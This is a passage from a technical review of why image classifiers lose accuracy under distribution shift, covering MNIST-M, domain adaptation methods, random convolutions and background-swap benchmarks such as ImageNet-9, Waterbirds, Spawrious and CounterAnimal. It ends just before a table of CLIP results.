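Simplicity helps explain the result on binary shiftMNIST, where classifiers relied on a single pixel instead of the digit. A linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from the pixel's position, but is only 88 percent accurate when it uses the handwriting. Wolff and Wolff would attribute the same result to the pixel's consistency. The two explanations overlap a good deal, because a feature that varies a lot within its class usually needs a more complicated boundary.

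Neither account applies directly to MNIST-M, because MNIST's background offers no shortcut. Although the background is the same colour for every digit, where it shows can still help identify the digit. Most zeros, for example, have a dark centre, so a network could treat a bright centre as evidence against a 0. This simple rule works well on MNIST, but in MNIST-M the background photograph can make the centre bright whatever the digit is. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a preference for simple cues could hurt a network even when the background offers no shortcut.

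### Geometric and statistical skews

Simplicity bias does not explain why a classifier would use the background when the object's shape is just as simple and more reliable. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this case in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their setting, a linear boundary on the shape features classifies everything correctly, and the background is a single number that agrees with the label most of the time. They found two reasons why the trained classifier still uses the background.

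**Geometric skew** affects the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that fitting more examples requires larger weights, probably because a larger set contains more unusual cases. A classifier that uses shape alone needs shape weights large enough to fit every example. If it also uses the background, which agrees with the label in the majority of examples, the shape weights only have to be large enough to classify the minority correctly. This takes smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier gives the background some weight.

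Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. The weight w on a background coded as +1 or −1 then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background changes an example's score by 2w, which is at least 1.2, so an example with a score of exactly 1 is then misclassified. As the link between background and label disappears, the minority grows to half of the data, r approaches 1 and w approaches 0.

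To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues split MNIST into the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and added a background value that matched the label to varying degrees in training but never at test time. Test accuracy was lower when the link in training had been stronger.

**Statistical skew** comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start of training, all examples have about the same influence. If the background agrees with the label with probability p, the first steps push its weight in proportion to

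p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is 0.8 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is one half. Later steps can correct the mistake, but by then most examples have a small loss and the slopes are tiny. The background's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring t, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

To separate the two skews, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with each background, so the background was uninformative. They then made a second training set by duplicating the images whose background agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image does not change which weights can classify it, so the geometry stayed the same and only the frequencies changed. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the background, both with MNIST digits and with CIFAR-10 photographs.

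Both skews vanish when the background carries no information about the label, so they do not explain the drop on MNIST-M. Another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues comes much closer to explaining it. They drew a line in the last colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class, and made it brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27 percent. The line never predicted the class, but it shared a channel with the picture, so the weights applied to the picture also multiplied the line. Difference blending similarly mixes the digit and the photograph at every pixel.

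Whether more training data would help also depends on the kind of shift. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) analyses linear regression under concept shift, where the relationship between input and label changes. In one version, some features still predict the outcome at test time and the rest become useless. If all features vary equally, more training data reduces the test error when more than half of them remain useful and increases it when fewer than half do. Under a pure covariate shift, the same model approaches the correct answer as the data grow, provided that the training inputs vary in every direction. MNIST's backgrounds do not, so even unlimited white-on-black digits might leave much of the accuracy drop in place.

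### Outputs that drift towards a constant

None of these theories predicts what a network will output when it fails. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move towards one fixed prediction. This prediction is close to the best one that could be made without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on MNIST, it gives each digit a probability of about 10 percent.

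Kang and colleagues saw this across eight data sets, three kinds of loss, and both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data, much as the proxy A-distance does. The more easily this classifier separated the two, the closer the original network's outputs generally were to the constant.

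Researchers traced the effect through a small network trained on upright MNIST digits and tested on rotated ones. A trained layer responds strongly to the few combinations of features that are common in training. Unfamiliar images produce features that fit these combinations less well, so the responses shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every image.

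Adversarial changes to MNIST digits were an exception, making the responses larger and moving the outputs away from the constant. Speckled noise had the same effect in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates rose as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles.

They did not test MNIST-M, and it is hard to predict which pattern it would follow. Rotating a digit barely changes its total brightness, but MNIST-M's difference blending fills the dark background with light and edges, which could easily produce larger responses, as the speckled noise did.

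A drift towards the constant would not by itself explain the lost accuracy either. If all ten scores shrink by the same proportion, the highest stays highest and the answer does not change. Accuracy falls only if the remaining signal is distorted, or so weak that small differences between the biases determine the answer. A signal that weak would make the network choose a few digits far too often. LeNet-5 chose 4 and 6 far too often when Hosseini and colleagues tested it on inverted digits, but a distorted signal could also have caused this.

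## What retraining shows about the cause

Untrained weights, reversed edges and photographic clutter could each explain some of the errors on MNIST-M, and the scores of one trained network aren't enough to tell these causes apart. Retraining the network on different data can help. For example, if it became much more accurate on MNIST-M after training on digits of both polarities, reversed polarity was probably part of the cause.

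When retraining improves accuracy, the cause can still be unclear. Most remedies change several properties of the training images at once, and the extra variety may help a network for reasons that have little to do with the property being tested. If accuracy doesn't improve, the result is even harder to interpret, because the suspected cause may be real and the training may have gone badly.

### Domain-adversarial training

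Ganin and Lempitsky introduced MNIST-M to test a remedy called domain-adversarial training. It uses labelled MNIST digits and unlabelled MNIST-M images, and aims to make the network's features similar for both sets, for the theoretical reasons given in the previous section. The network has three parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, the label predictor identifies the digit from that list, and the domain classifier predicts from the same list whether the image came from MNIST or MNIST-M.

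One training step goes as follows:

1. The feature extractor processes 128 images, half from each set.
2. The label predictor names the digit in the MNIST images, which gives the label loss L_y. The MNIST-M images have no labels and are left out here.
3. The domain classifier guesses the origin of all 128 images, which gives the domain loss L_d.
4. The training program adjusts the label predictor to lower L_y and the domain classifier to lower L_d.
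5. It adjusts the feature extractor to lower L_y and to raise L_d.

For a weight θ in the feature extractor, the last step is

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

where μ is the step size and λ sets how much the domain loss counts. Suppose that λ is 1 and that the slopes of the label loss and the domain loss are 0.2 and 0.5. Ordinary training would lower the weight by 0.2μ. Here the bracket equals −0.3, so the weight rises by 0.3μ. This makes the digits slightly harder to name but makes the two sets harder to tell apart.

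Ganin and colleagues implement the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so standard training software can do the rest. They also phase the effect in, with

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The domain classifier's early guesses are mostly noise, and the feature extractor would gain nothing from responding to them.

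The method is meant to weaken features that reveal which set an image came from. A feature that measures average brightness, for example, would be low for most MNIST images and high for most MNIST-M images, so the domain classifier would soon rely on it, and the reversed gradient would then weaken it. A feature that detects the end of a stroke in both sets should remain, because the label predictor needs it and it would be of little use to the domain classifier.

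With this training, accuracy on MNIST-M rose from 52.25 to 76.66 percent. Training on labelled MNIST-M images gave 95.96 percent, so the share of the gap that the method covered is

(76.66 − 52.25)/(95.96 − 52.25) = 24.41/43.71

or about 56 percent. Ganin and colleagues' table gives 52.9 percent instead. For subspace alignment, an older method that reached 56.90 percent, the table gives 4.1 percent where the accuracies imply 10.6. The percentages for their three other digit and traffic-sign tasks are correct. Both of the wrong ones would fit a source-only accuracy of about 55 percent, so they may be left over from an earlier run.

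The same method did far worse in pytorch-ada, where it raised accuracy only from 34.0 to 37.5 percent. A conditional variant reached 68.4 percent, and a version of it that gives more weight to confident predictions reached 69.6 percent. In both, the domain classifier also uses the predicted digit, so the training is meant to match 3s with 3s instead of matching the two sets as a whole. This addresses the risk, described in the previous section, that the features of MNIST-M 3s end up among those of MNIST 8s.

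The conditional variants also raised accuracy on MNIST from 89.0 to 98.7 percent, so some of their gain on MNIST-M may come from fixing whatever went wrong with ordinary training in that library. Anyone who tried only the plain version there might have concluded that mismatched features contributed little to the accuracy loss on MNIST-M.

Neither version works for a network trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN. Ganin and colleagues report this task as a failure of their method. In pytorch-ada, the conditional variant lowered accuracy on SVHN from 16.4 to 11.5 percent, close to the accuracy of guessing, and lowered accuracy on MNIST from 91.6 to 67.0 percent.

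### Adapting without the original digits

Later adaptation methods close nearly all of the gap on MNIST-M. Li and colleagues list accuracies of 89.5 percent for associative domain adaptation, 97.7 for VADA, 98.2 for PixelDA and 98.9 for DIRT-T, which starts from a network trained with VADA. Networks trained on labelled MNIST-M images score about as high, so newer methods have almost no room to improve.

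Li and colleagues' own result is more informative about the cause. They trained a network on MNIST, then adapted it using only unlabelled MNIST-M images. Its accuracy on MNIST-M rose from 54.2 to 98.5 percent, or to 99.2 percent when the MNIST digits were also available during adaptation.

The method adds two networks to the classifier. A generator receives a digit label and some random numbers and produces an image. A discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's images from real MNIST-M images. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and the classifier assigns to the requested digit. The classifier then trains on the generated images and their labels, which improves the feedback it gives the generator, and the cycle repeats.

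Two further terms keep the process stable. One penalizes the squared distance between the classifier's current weights and its original ones. The other rewards confident answers on real MNIST-M images and penalizes answers that change when the image changes slightly, which pushes the boundaries between digits into regions with few images. Li and colleagues removed these terms one at a time from a smaller network:

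| Training of the smaller network | Accuracy on MNIST-M (%) |
|---|---|
| MNIST only | 50.3 ± 0.7 |
| Generated images | 91.8 ± 0.5 |
| Generated images and weight penalty | 94.2 ± 0.3 |
| All terms | 97.0 ± 0.1 |

Without the generated images, training did not converge.

During adaptation, the only information about which digit an MNIST-M image shows comes from the classifier, which is initially wrong on nearly half of the images. Adaptation can succeed only if the errors are scattered enough for the correct answers to dominate. If the classifier had consistently labelled 3s as 8s, the generator would have learned to draw 3s when given the label 8, and the classifier would have become more confident in its mistake. The imaginary classifier from the previous section, which adds one to every coloured digit, would never recover. So a network trained on MNIST probably retains much correct information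 about most MNIST-M digits, which agrees with what Johansson and colleagues found when they refitted the later layers.

Adaptation does little to show which visual change lowers accuracy, though. MNIST-M images combine new colours, reversed polarity, weaker contrast and photographic texture, and a network that trains on them can adjust to any or all of them. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers have to leave MNIST-M out of training and make particular changes to MNIST digits instead.

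### Searching for difficult images

One way to do this is to let the network's own errors determine the changes. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start with 10,000 MNIST digits and train a small convolutional network for a while. They then alter each digit x₀ in 15 small steps to increase

loss(x) − (γ/2) ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖²

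where g(x) is the list of features in the network's last hidden layer. The first term favours images that the network gets wrong. The second keeps the features close to those of the original digit, on the theory that an image with similar features still shows the same thing even if its pixels have changed a lot. The altered images join the training set with their old labels, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

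Volpi and colleagues tested 44 combinations of γ and the number of cycles. On MNIST-M, 43 of them beat the 54.8 percent accuracy of ordinary training. Accuracy across all 44 ranged from 53.9 to 60.1 percent, so the improvement is real but small. On USPS, whose digits look much like MNIST's, every combination scored slightly below the ordinary network's 78.9 percent.

They also compared their method with ADDA, an adversarial adaptation method that uses unlabelled target images, and found ADDA only slightly ahead on MNIST-M. Li and colleagues list ADDA at 80.7 percent. As with domain-adversarial training in pytorch-ada, ADDA seems to have worked well for one group and poorly for another, so one low score for a remedy is weak evidence against the cause it addresses.

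The search for altered images probably doesn't go far enough. Each image starts as a white digit on black, and the penalty discourages large changes to its features. If the network's features respond differently to black-on-white digits, which is the fault that needs correcting, then inverting the colors of a 3 changes its features a lot, and the penalty steers the search away from doing so.

A later method, M-ADA, pushes the images further from MNIST by training a second network to reproduce MNIST digits and favouring altered images that this network reproduces badly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, list M-ADA at 67.94 percent on MNIST-M. Their own method, which does not search for altered images, reaches 87.9 percent.

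### Random convolutions

Xu and colleagues replace each training image with a filtered copy that keeps the same label. For each image, the program picks a filter size of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels and draws new random weights, which are never trained. Each of the three output channels has its own filter, which combines all three input channels.

Random filters keep large shapes because patches inside the same object usually look alike, and similar patches stay similar after filtering. Xu and colleagues checked this on real pictures by comparing the difference between two patches before and after a random filter. For the middle 80 percent of pairs, the filter multiplied the difference by between 0.56 and 2.87. The filter scrambles shapes smaller than itself, so Xu and colleagues describe the method as randomizing local texture while keeping global shape.

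That description fits photographs better than MNIST. MNIST's black background is uniform, and a filter of any size leaves a uniform area uniform. The filtered digits therefore still have plain backgrounds, except near the strokes and the image border, so training on them gives a network no examples of digits on textured backgrounds.

The smallest filter, 1 by 1 pixel, cannot affect texture at all. It only changes colours, and on MNIST its effect is easy to work out. The three input channels have the same value x, so an output channel is

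(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) x = s x

Xu and colleagues draw the weights from a distribution that gives s a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each output channel has its own s, which is negative half the time. A negative s reverses the contrast polarity in that channel, so strokes can be lighter than the background in red and darker in blue.

This is very close to difference blending. If the program codes black as −1 and white as +1, the recoloured digit has a background of −s and a stroke of s. On the same scale, difference blending on a plain patch of value q gives a background of q and a stroke of −q. The two operations therefore produce the same images, except for the grey edge pixels and the range of values. With other codings of black and white, the match is less exact, but the polarity still reverses half the time.

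Xu and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and compared several changes to the training images, with five runs each:

| Change to the images | Accuracy on MNIST-M (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.87 ± 3.73 |
| Grey images in training and testing | 58.41 ± 0.99 |
| Random brightness, contrast and saturation | 62.72 ± 0.66 |
| Fixed filter that emphasizes edges | 70.22 ± 2.73 |
| Random 1-by-1 filters on a tenth of the images | 83.53 ± 0.37 |
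| Random 1-by-1 filters on all images | 86.27 ± 0.42 |
| Random filters of 1 to 7 pixels on half of the images | 86.08 ± 0.27 |
| The same, with a consistency penalty | 87.67 ± 0.37 |

The consistency penalty increases when the network's predictions differ across three randomly filtered copies of the same digit. The highest score, 87.89 percent, came from a related version that blends filtered and original images and adds some standard image changes.

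Recolouring alone provides 27 of the 29 points gained between ordinary training and the best result. Larger filters add about one point when half of the images are filtered, and the consistency penalty adds one or two more. For MNIST-M, the benefit comes mostly from new colours and reversed polarity, even though the paper presents the method as a way to address texture.

Random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation also alter the look of every digit, but they add less than four points of accuracy. On a grey image, changing the saturation does nothing, and changing the brightness or contrast affects all three channels in the same way. These changes can make a digit paler or brighter, but they do not turn a light stroke on a dark background into a dark stroke on a light one, as random 1-by-1 filters often do.

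Random filters also make the three channels differ, so some of their benefit could come from training the colour weights that ordinary MNIST training leaves at their random starting values. Accuracy did not improve in the test with grey images, which is evidence against a large effect, but errors on digits that nearly vanish in grey could have offset a real gain. Multiplying all three channels by the same random number, positive or negative, would better isolate the effect of polarity.

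Recolouring the training images seems to help mainly on test sets with coloured digits, rather than improving digit classifiers in general. Applying 1-by-1 filters to half of the images raised accuracy by 26 points on MNIST-M, 23 on SVHN and 19 on the synthetic digits, all of which have coloured digits. Accuracy rose only from 79.27 to 80.31 percent on USPS and from 88.20 to 88.66 percent on average across the corruptions in MNIST-C, and it stayed between 98 and 99 percent on MNIST. This pattern is much better evidence about the role of colour and polarity than similar gains on every test set would be.

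Xu and colleagues used target labels to choose their settings, picking those with the highest average accuracy on the four target sets, so their best scores are slightly inflated. This hardly matters for the main finding, because accuracy on MNIST-M stayed between 83.5 and 86.3 percent for every proportion of recoloured images they tried, from a tenth to all of them.

Networks trained on labelled MNIST-M images reach 96 to 99 percent accuracy, 8 to 11 points above the best random-filter result. Photographic texture plausibly explains much of this gap, since the filtered digits have none behind them. Faint strokes on mid-grey patches are another plausible cause. However, these numbers do not establish how much of the original drop each cause accounts for. Texture may do more harm to a network that already has trouble with polarity, in which case fixing the polarity also removes some of the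 damage done by texture.

### Brightness without polarity

MNIST-M backgrounds are also much brighter on average than MNIST's black ones, and this might have caused most of the accuracy loss by shifting the network's responses. Normalization is an easy way to test this because it can remove differences in brightness and contrast without new training images.

Instance normalization, in the form that matters here, subtracts the mean of each colour channel in an image and divides by that channel's standard deviation. Consider a fully white digit blended into a plain patch of value p, and let f be the fraction of pixels that belong to the stroke. The background has the value p and the stroke has 255 − p. After normalization, for p below 127.5,

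background = −√(f/(1 − f)), stroke = √((1 − f)/f)

The patch value p now affects only the signs of the results, not their sizes. With f at 0.13, roughly right for MNIST, the background is −0.39 and the stroke is 2.59 for every dark patch, including pure black. For p above 127.5, both signs flip, giving 0.39 and −2.59.

Normalization removes differences in brightness and contrast but not polarity, so on plain patches it would turn each channel of an MNIST-M image into either an ordinary MNIST digit or its exact negative. In experiments by Babaiee and Hosseini and their colleagues, networks trained on MNIST score about 99 percent on ordinary digits and about 30 percent on inverted ones. An even mixture of the two would give about 65 percent. This estimate is crude, since channels can differ in polarity and real patches have texture, but it suggests that normalization alone should recover only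 a modest part of the drop.

Xu and colleagues' comparison includes a similar test, using an edge-emphasizing filter. The filter, a Laplacian of Gaussian, subtracts the surroundings of each pixel from its centre. Its weights are designed to sum to zero, so a plain background gives no response whatever its brightness. If the test images also went through the filter, as they normally would with a fixed filter, it removed the background's overall brightness from the network's input, but reversed strokes still gave reversed responses. Accuracy rose by 11 points, compared with 27 for recolouring, so brightness probably matters, but less than polarity and colour. The filter also weakens gradual shading in the photographs and strengthens fine texture, so the 11-point gain does not isolate the effect of brightness.

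Recalculating batch-normalization averages on MNIST-M images has a similar limit, because it gives each feature only one shift and one positive scale for a whole batch of images. It can correct a feature that is too high on average, but it cannot make an edge filter respond correctly to light strokes in one image and dark strokes in the next.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept working on the single-source protocol. The table includes methods listed in two recent papers, *Dealing with the Evil Twins* and *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*.

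| Method | MNIST-M (%) | Average of four sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, as listed in both papers | 52.7 | 49.3 |
| M-ADA | 67.9 | 59.5 |
| PDEN | 82.2 | 74.8 |
| L2D | 87.3 | 74.5 |
| Xu and colleagues, best version | 87.9 | 74.6 |
| MetaCNN | 88.3 | 78.8 |
| *Dealing with the Evil Twins* | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* | 85.2 | 82.7 |

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) has the highest average and claims the best result on each of the four sets. Its MNIST-M result is the best only among the methods it compares, which do not include L2D, MetaCNN or random convolutions. MetaCNN (2022) has the highest MNIST-M score in the table, and random convolutions (2020) scored within half a point of it. Most of the progress since then has been on SVHN, the synthetic digits and USPS.

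L2D, like Xu and colleagues' method, passes digits through random filters, but it also learns to shift the results further from the originals. The 2026 method trains with five groups of altered digits. One group includes inverted images, and another uses solarization, which inverts only the pixels above a chosen brightness. Training therefore includes reversed polarity along with rotation, sharpened detail and missing pieces, and the scores do not show how much each contributes.

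The method also adjusts the network's features using a summary of each batch of images. If it does this with batches of MNIST-M images at test time, the network adapts to their general appearance, so its score is not quite comparable with that of a network that handles each image separately.

*Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) addresses a different problem, which is that a network trained on a series of random changes to the images tends to forget what it learned from earlier ones. The remedy is to save a copy of the weights occasionally and later average the 80 percent of weights that have changed most with their saved values. Compared with the same random changes alone, this raised accuracy from 65.42 to 80.54 percent on the synthetic digits, but only from 77.09 to 77.79 percent on MNIST-M. Forgetting evidently reduced accuracy a lot on the synthetic digits and very little on MNIST-M.

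### Why varied digit collections help so little

In the leave-one-out protocol, networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and synthetic digits together score only about 59 to 63 percent on MNIST-M, even though SVHN and the synthetic digits both contain coloured backgrounds and dark digits on light backgrounds. This suggests that unfamiliar colours and polarity are not the main problem. Xu and colleagues' network scored 58.87 percent after training on MNIST alone, and 83.53 percent after they recoloured a tenth of the MNIST digits. The networks and training sets differ between these experiments, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

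The most likely explanation is that the three collections contain no handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. All the handwritten digits in the training data are white on black, and all the digits on coloured backgrounds are printed or imitate print. A network can get every training image right by learning to read handwriting on black and print on colour, but MNIST-M requires it to read handwriting on colour. Random recolouring adds the missing examples by presenting the same handwritten 4 in many colours and both polarities, always with the label 4.

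Training on strokes of a single colour cannot explain why networks trained on digits from house fronts or Windows fonts stay near 60 percent on MNIST-M. MNIST-M strokes have texture because the photograph shows through them as well as around them, and a single stroke can change from light to dark along its length. Digits from house fronts and Windows fonts mostly have strokes of one colour. But so do MNIST digits after a 1-by-1 filter, and networks trained on those reach 86 percent.

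Training on MNIST, SVHN and the synthetic digits, with only the MNIST digits randomly recoloured, would test this explanation. If accuracy on MNIST-M is low because the training set lacks MNIST digits in varied colours, it should rise to around 85 percent. Recolouring only SVHN and the synthetic digits should then make little difference, even though it would add at least as many new colours to the training set.

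## Background swaps in photographs

Photographs of objects, unlike MNIST digits, have varied backgrounds that often help to predict the label. Fish tend to appear in water and vehicles on roads. A network trained on thousands of such backgrounds should lose less accuracy on a new one than a network trained on black backgrounds loses on a photo patch. But it can also learn to rely on the background to predict the label. Researchers have tested how much networks do this by moving objects from one photograph to another.

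### ImageNet-9

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) merged some of these classes into nine broad ones: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. Their set, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs per class, each with a box that marks the object. They used a program called GrabCut to estimate which pixels belonged to the object, then cut it out and pasted it onto the background of another photograph.

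The same-class test pastes a dog onto the background of another dog photograph. The random-class test takes the new background from a randomly chosen class. Both tests use the same rough cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures only the effect of the background's class.

The table shows five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs from the same nine classes. For the last column, they covered the object's whole bounding box with pieces of the surrounding background. Random guessing would be correct about 11 percent of the time.

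| Unaltered photographs (%) | Same-class background (%) | Random-class background (%) | Background gap (points) | Background only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| 95.7 | 86.7 | 69.4 | 17.3 | 43.6 |
| 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| 97.2 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 | 45.1 |
| 97.6 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 | 45.7 |

More accurate networks lost less accuracy when the background changed. They were also slightly better at predicting the class from the background alone. Presumably they extract more information from the whole picture, so the object rather than the background more often determines the prediction.

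Networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps, from 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the finer classes or the larger number of photographs could explain this, and found no support for either.

The network in the middle row loses 6.4 points of accuracy when the test objects are placed on same-class backgrounds, and another 14.3 when the background's class is random. This total of about 21 points is less than half of what Ganin and colleagues' network probably lost between MNIST and MNIST-M, even though a background in ImageNet-9 can also be typical of the wrong class. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result fits the idea that training on varied backgrounds prevents much of the accuracy loss that unfamiliar backgrounds cause.

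Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5 percent of the objects, they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most harmful insect backgrounds made the network classify up to 52 percent of the other objects as insects. The 87.5 percent is a worst case over a large pool of backgrounds, so the random-class scores are a better guide to how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

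Training on objects with random backgrounds reduced the network's dependence on the background. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs in the random-class test, and 22.3 points more accurate in a test where each class always had the background of one particular other class. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to 15 percent, close to guessing. It was also less accurate on unaltered photographs, where using the background would have helped.

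### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a background shortcut if few test images contradict it. The Waterbirds data set, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced, makes those images easy to count separately. It consists of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and the classifier has to decide whether each bird is a landbird or a waterbird. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the sizes of the four training groups:

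| Bird | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95 percent. A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would therefore be 95 percent accurate on images with this mix, but would get every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Worst-group accuracy exposes this. It is the lowest of the accuracies in the four groups:

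WGA = min(A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄)

For the background-only classifier it is 0.

Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet50, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on the full training set. They then repeated the training without the counterexamples to the shortcut, which are the 240 images where the bird and background don't match.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with counterexamples (%) | Worst-group accuracy without counterexamples (%) |
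|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 ± 3.3 | 33.4 ± 4.4 |
| Heavy augmentation | 74.3 ± 2.3 | 15.9 ± 2.7 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 ± 1.6 | 27.6 ± 3.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7 ± 0.8 | 15.1 ± 1.9 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.4 |

With ordinary training, average accuracy on the full set was 93.6 percent, nearly 19 points above the worst group. Removing 5 percent of the training images lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 41 points, to well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. As with the coloured digits, a score below guessing shows that the model relied on a shortcut.

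Group DRO trains the model to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, and deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Both methods need some images whose background is unusual for their class, because reweighting cannot supply images that the training set lacks.

Heavy augmentation did not help in either setting. It combined random colour changes with mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Random recolouring helped with MNIST-M, but a photograph of a waterbird on water still shows water after its colours change. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that heavy augmentation even strengthened the bias towards the background. One possible reason is that CutMix divides the label according to area, so a patch showing only water can count as part of a waterbird.

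### How automated background swapping works

Roder and Schweighofer's own method breaks the link between bird and background by making new training images:

1. A person marks which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain part of the bird, in 287 training images. This took one annotator a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these images to find the bird, and then does so in the whole training set.
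3. The program cuts out each bird and fills the hole with AOT-GAN, a network that invents a plausible continuation of the surroundings.
4. During training, the program resizes, rotates and shifts a bird, then pastes it onto a filled background. It picks a class at random and takes the background from an image of that class, so either kind of bird is equally likely to get a background from a waterbird image.
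5. The classifier trains on these composites with the bird's original label.

The method cuts out the bird along a tight outline to leave its old background behind, and cuts the hole along a looser outline to keep bits of bird out of the new background. After training, the classifier takes ordinary whole images and no longer needs the other networks.

Finding the bird matters more than how well the hole left by removing it is filled. Filling the hole with the average colour of the background lowered accuracy by only a few points. Labels that missed parts of the bird lowered worst-group accuracy sharply, but labels that included too much background did little harm.

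Without counterexamples, the method scored 92.2 percent, 13.1 points above the next best, an earlier method by Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues that requires exact outlines of the birds. The advantage was larger with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With that network, swapping scored 89.8 percent, Chang's method 45.5 and ordinary training 21.4.

These scores probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. Waterbirds test images were made by pasting birds onto scenes, so training on pasted birds imitates how the test was made. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned all methods with counterexamples in the training data, using worst-group accuracy on validation images, and kept the same settings when they removed the counterexamples from training. Somebody who had no counterexamples could not do this. Neither point seems likely to account for a rise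 of almost 59 points over ordinary training.

### Generated dogs on unfamiliar ground

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) made the pictures in *Spawrious* with the image generator Stable Diffusion instead of pasting dogs onto backgrounds. They generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, and used a captioning program to discard pictures without a recognizable dog. All breeds are equally common, so a classifier cannot gain accuracy by favouring one.

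In the one-to-one version, each breed usually has its own background in training and appears against another breed's background in the test. In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. In the M2M-Hard split, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. The two pairs exchange backgrounds in the test.

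The background thus narrows the choice to two breeds, and the network needs the dog's appearance only to choose between them. The experiment that inverted the digits 0 to 4 had the same structure, but the network in that experiment almost always followed polarity. A ResNet50 with ordinary training did better on M2M-Hard, reaching 58.70 percent accuracy, so it must have used the dogs' appearance to override the background in many pictures. The best of six training methods reached 68.93 percent. All six scored 98 to 99 percent on new pictures with the training backgrounds.

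The names of the splits do not reliably indicate their difficulty. With the same ResNet50, ordinary training scored only 53.05 percent on M2M-Medium. Roder and Schweighofer point out that the paper and its software assign the many-to-many names differently, so later papers may report results under the same name for different pictures. In their test on M2M-Hard, background swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3 to 64.3 percent, a much smaller gain than on Waterbirds. Heavy augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy to 19.6 percent.

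### CLIP and CounterAnimal

Networks trained on a few thousand images might depend on backgrounds simply because their training sets are so small. CLIP models, by contrast, learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures from the web. One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, another part does the same for a text, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, a program compares its list with the lists for texts such as "A photo of ice bear", one for each class, and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those classes.

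Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal, a test for CLIP models. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each kind of animal from the nature website iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept only the animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percent between backgrounds. The final set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on the backgrounds where that model did best and 5,926 on those where it did worst.

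That model recognized 97.62 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.91 percent on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76 percent against the sky to 41.84 percent in trees. These are real photographs, so pasting cannot have caused the errors.

In the table of overall results, B, L and bigG are model sizes, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the width of an image patch in pixels.

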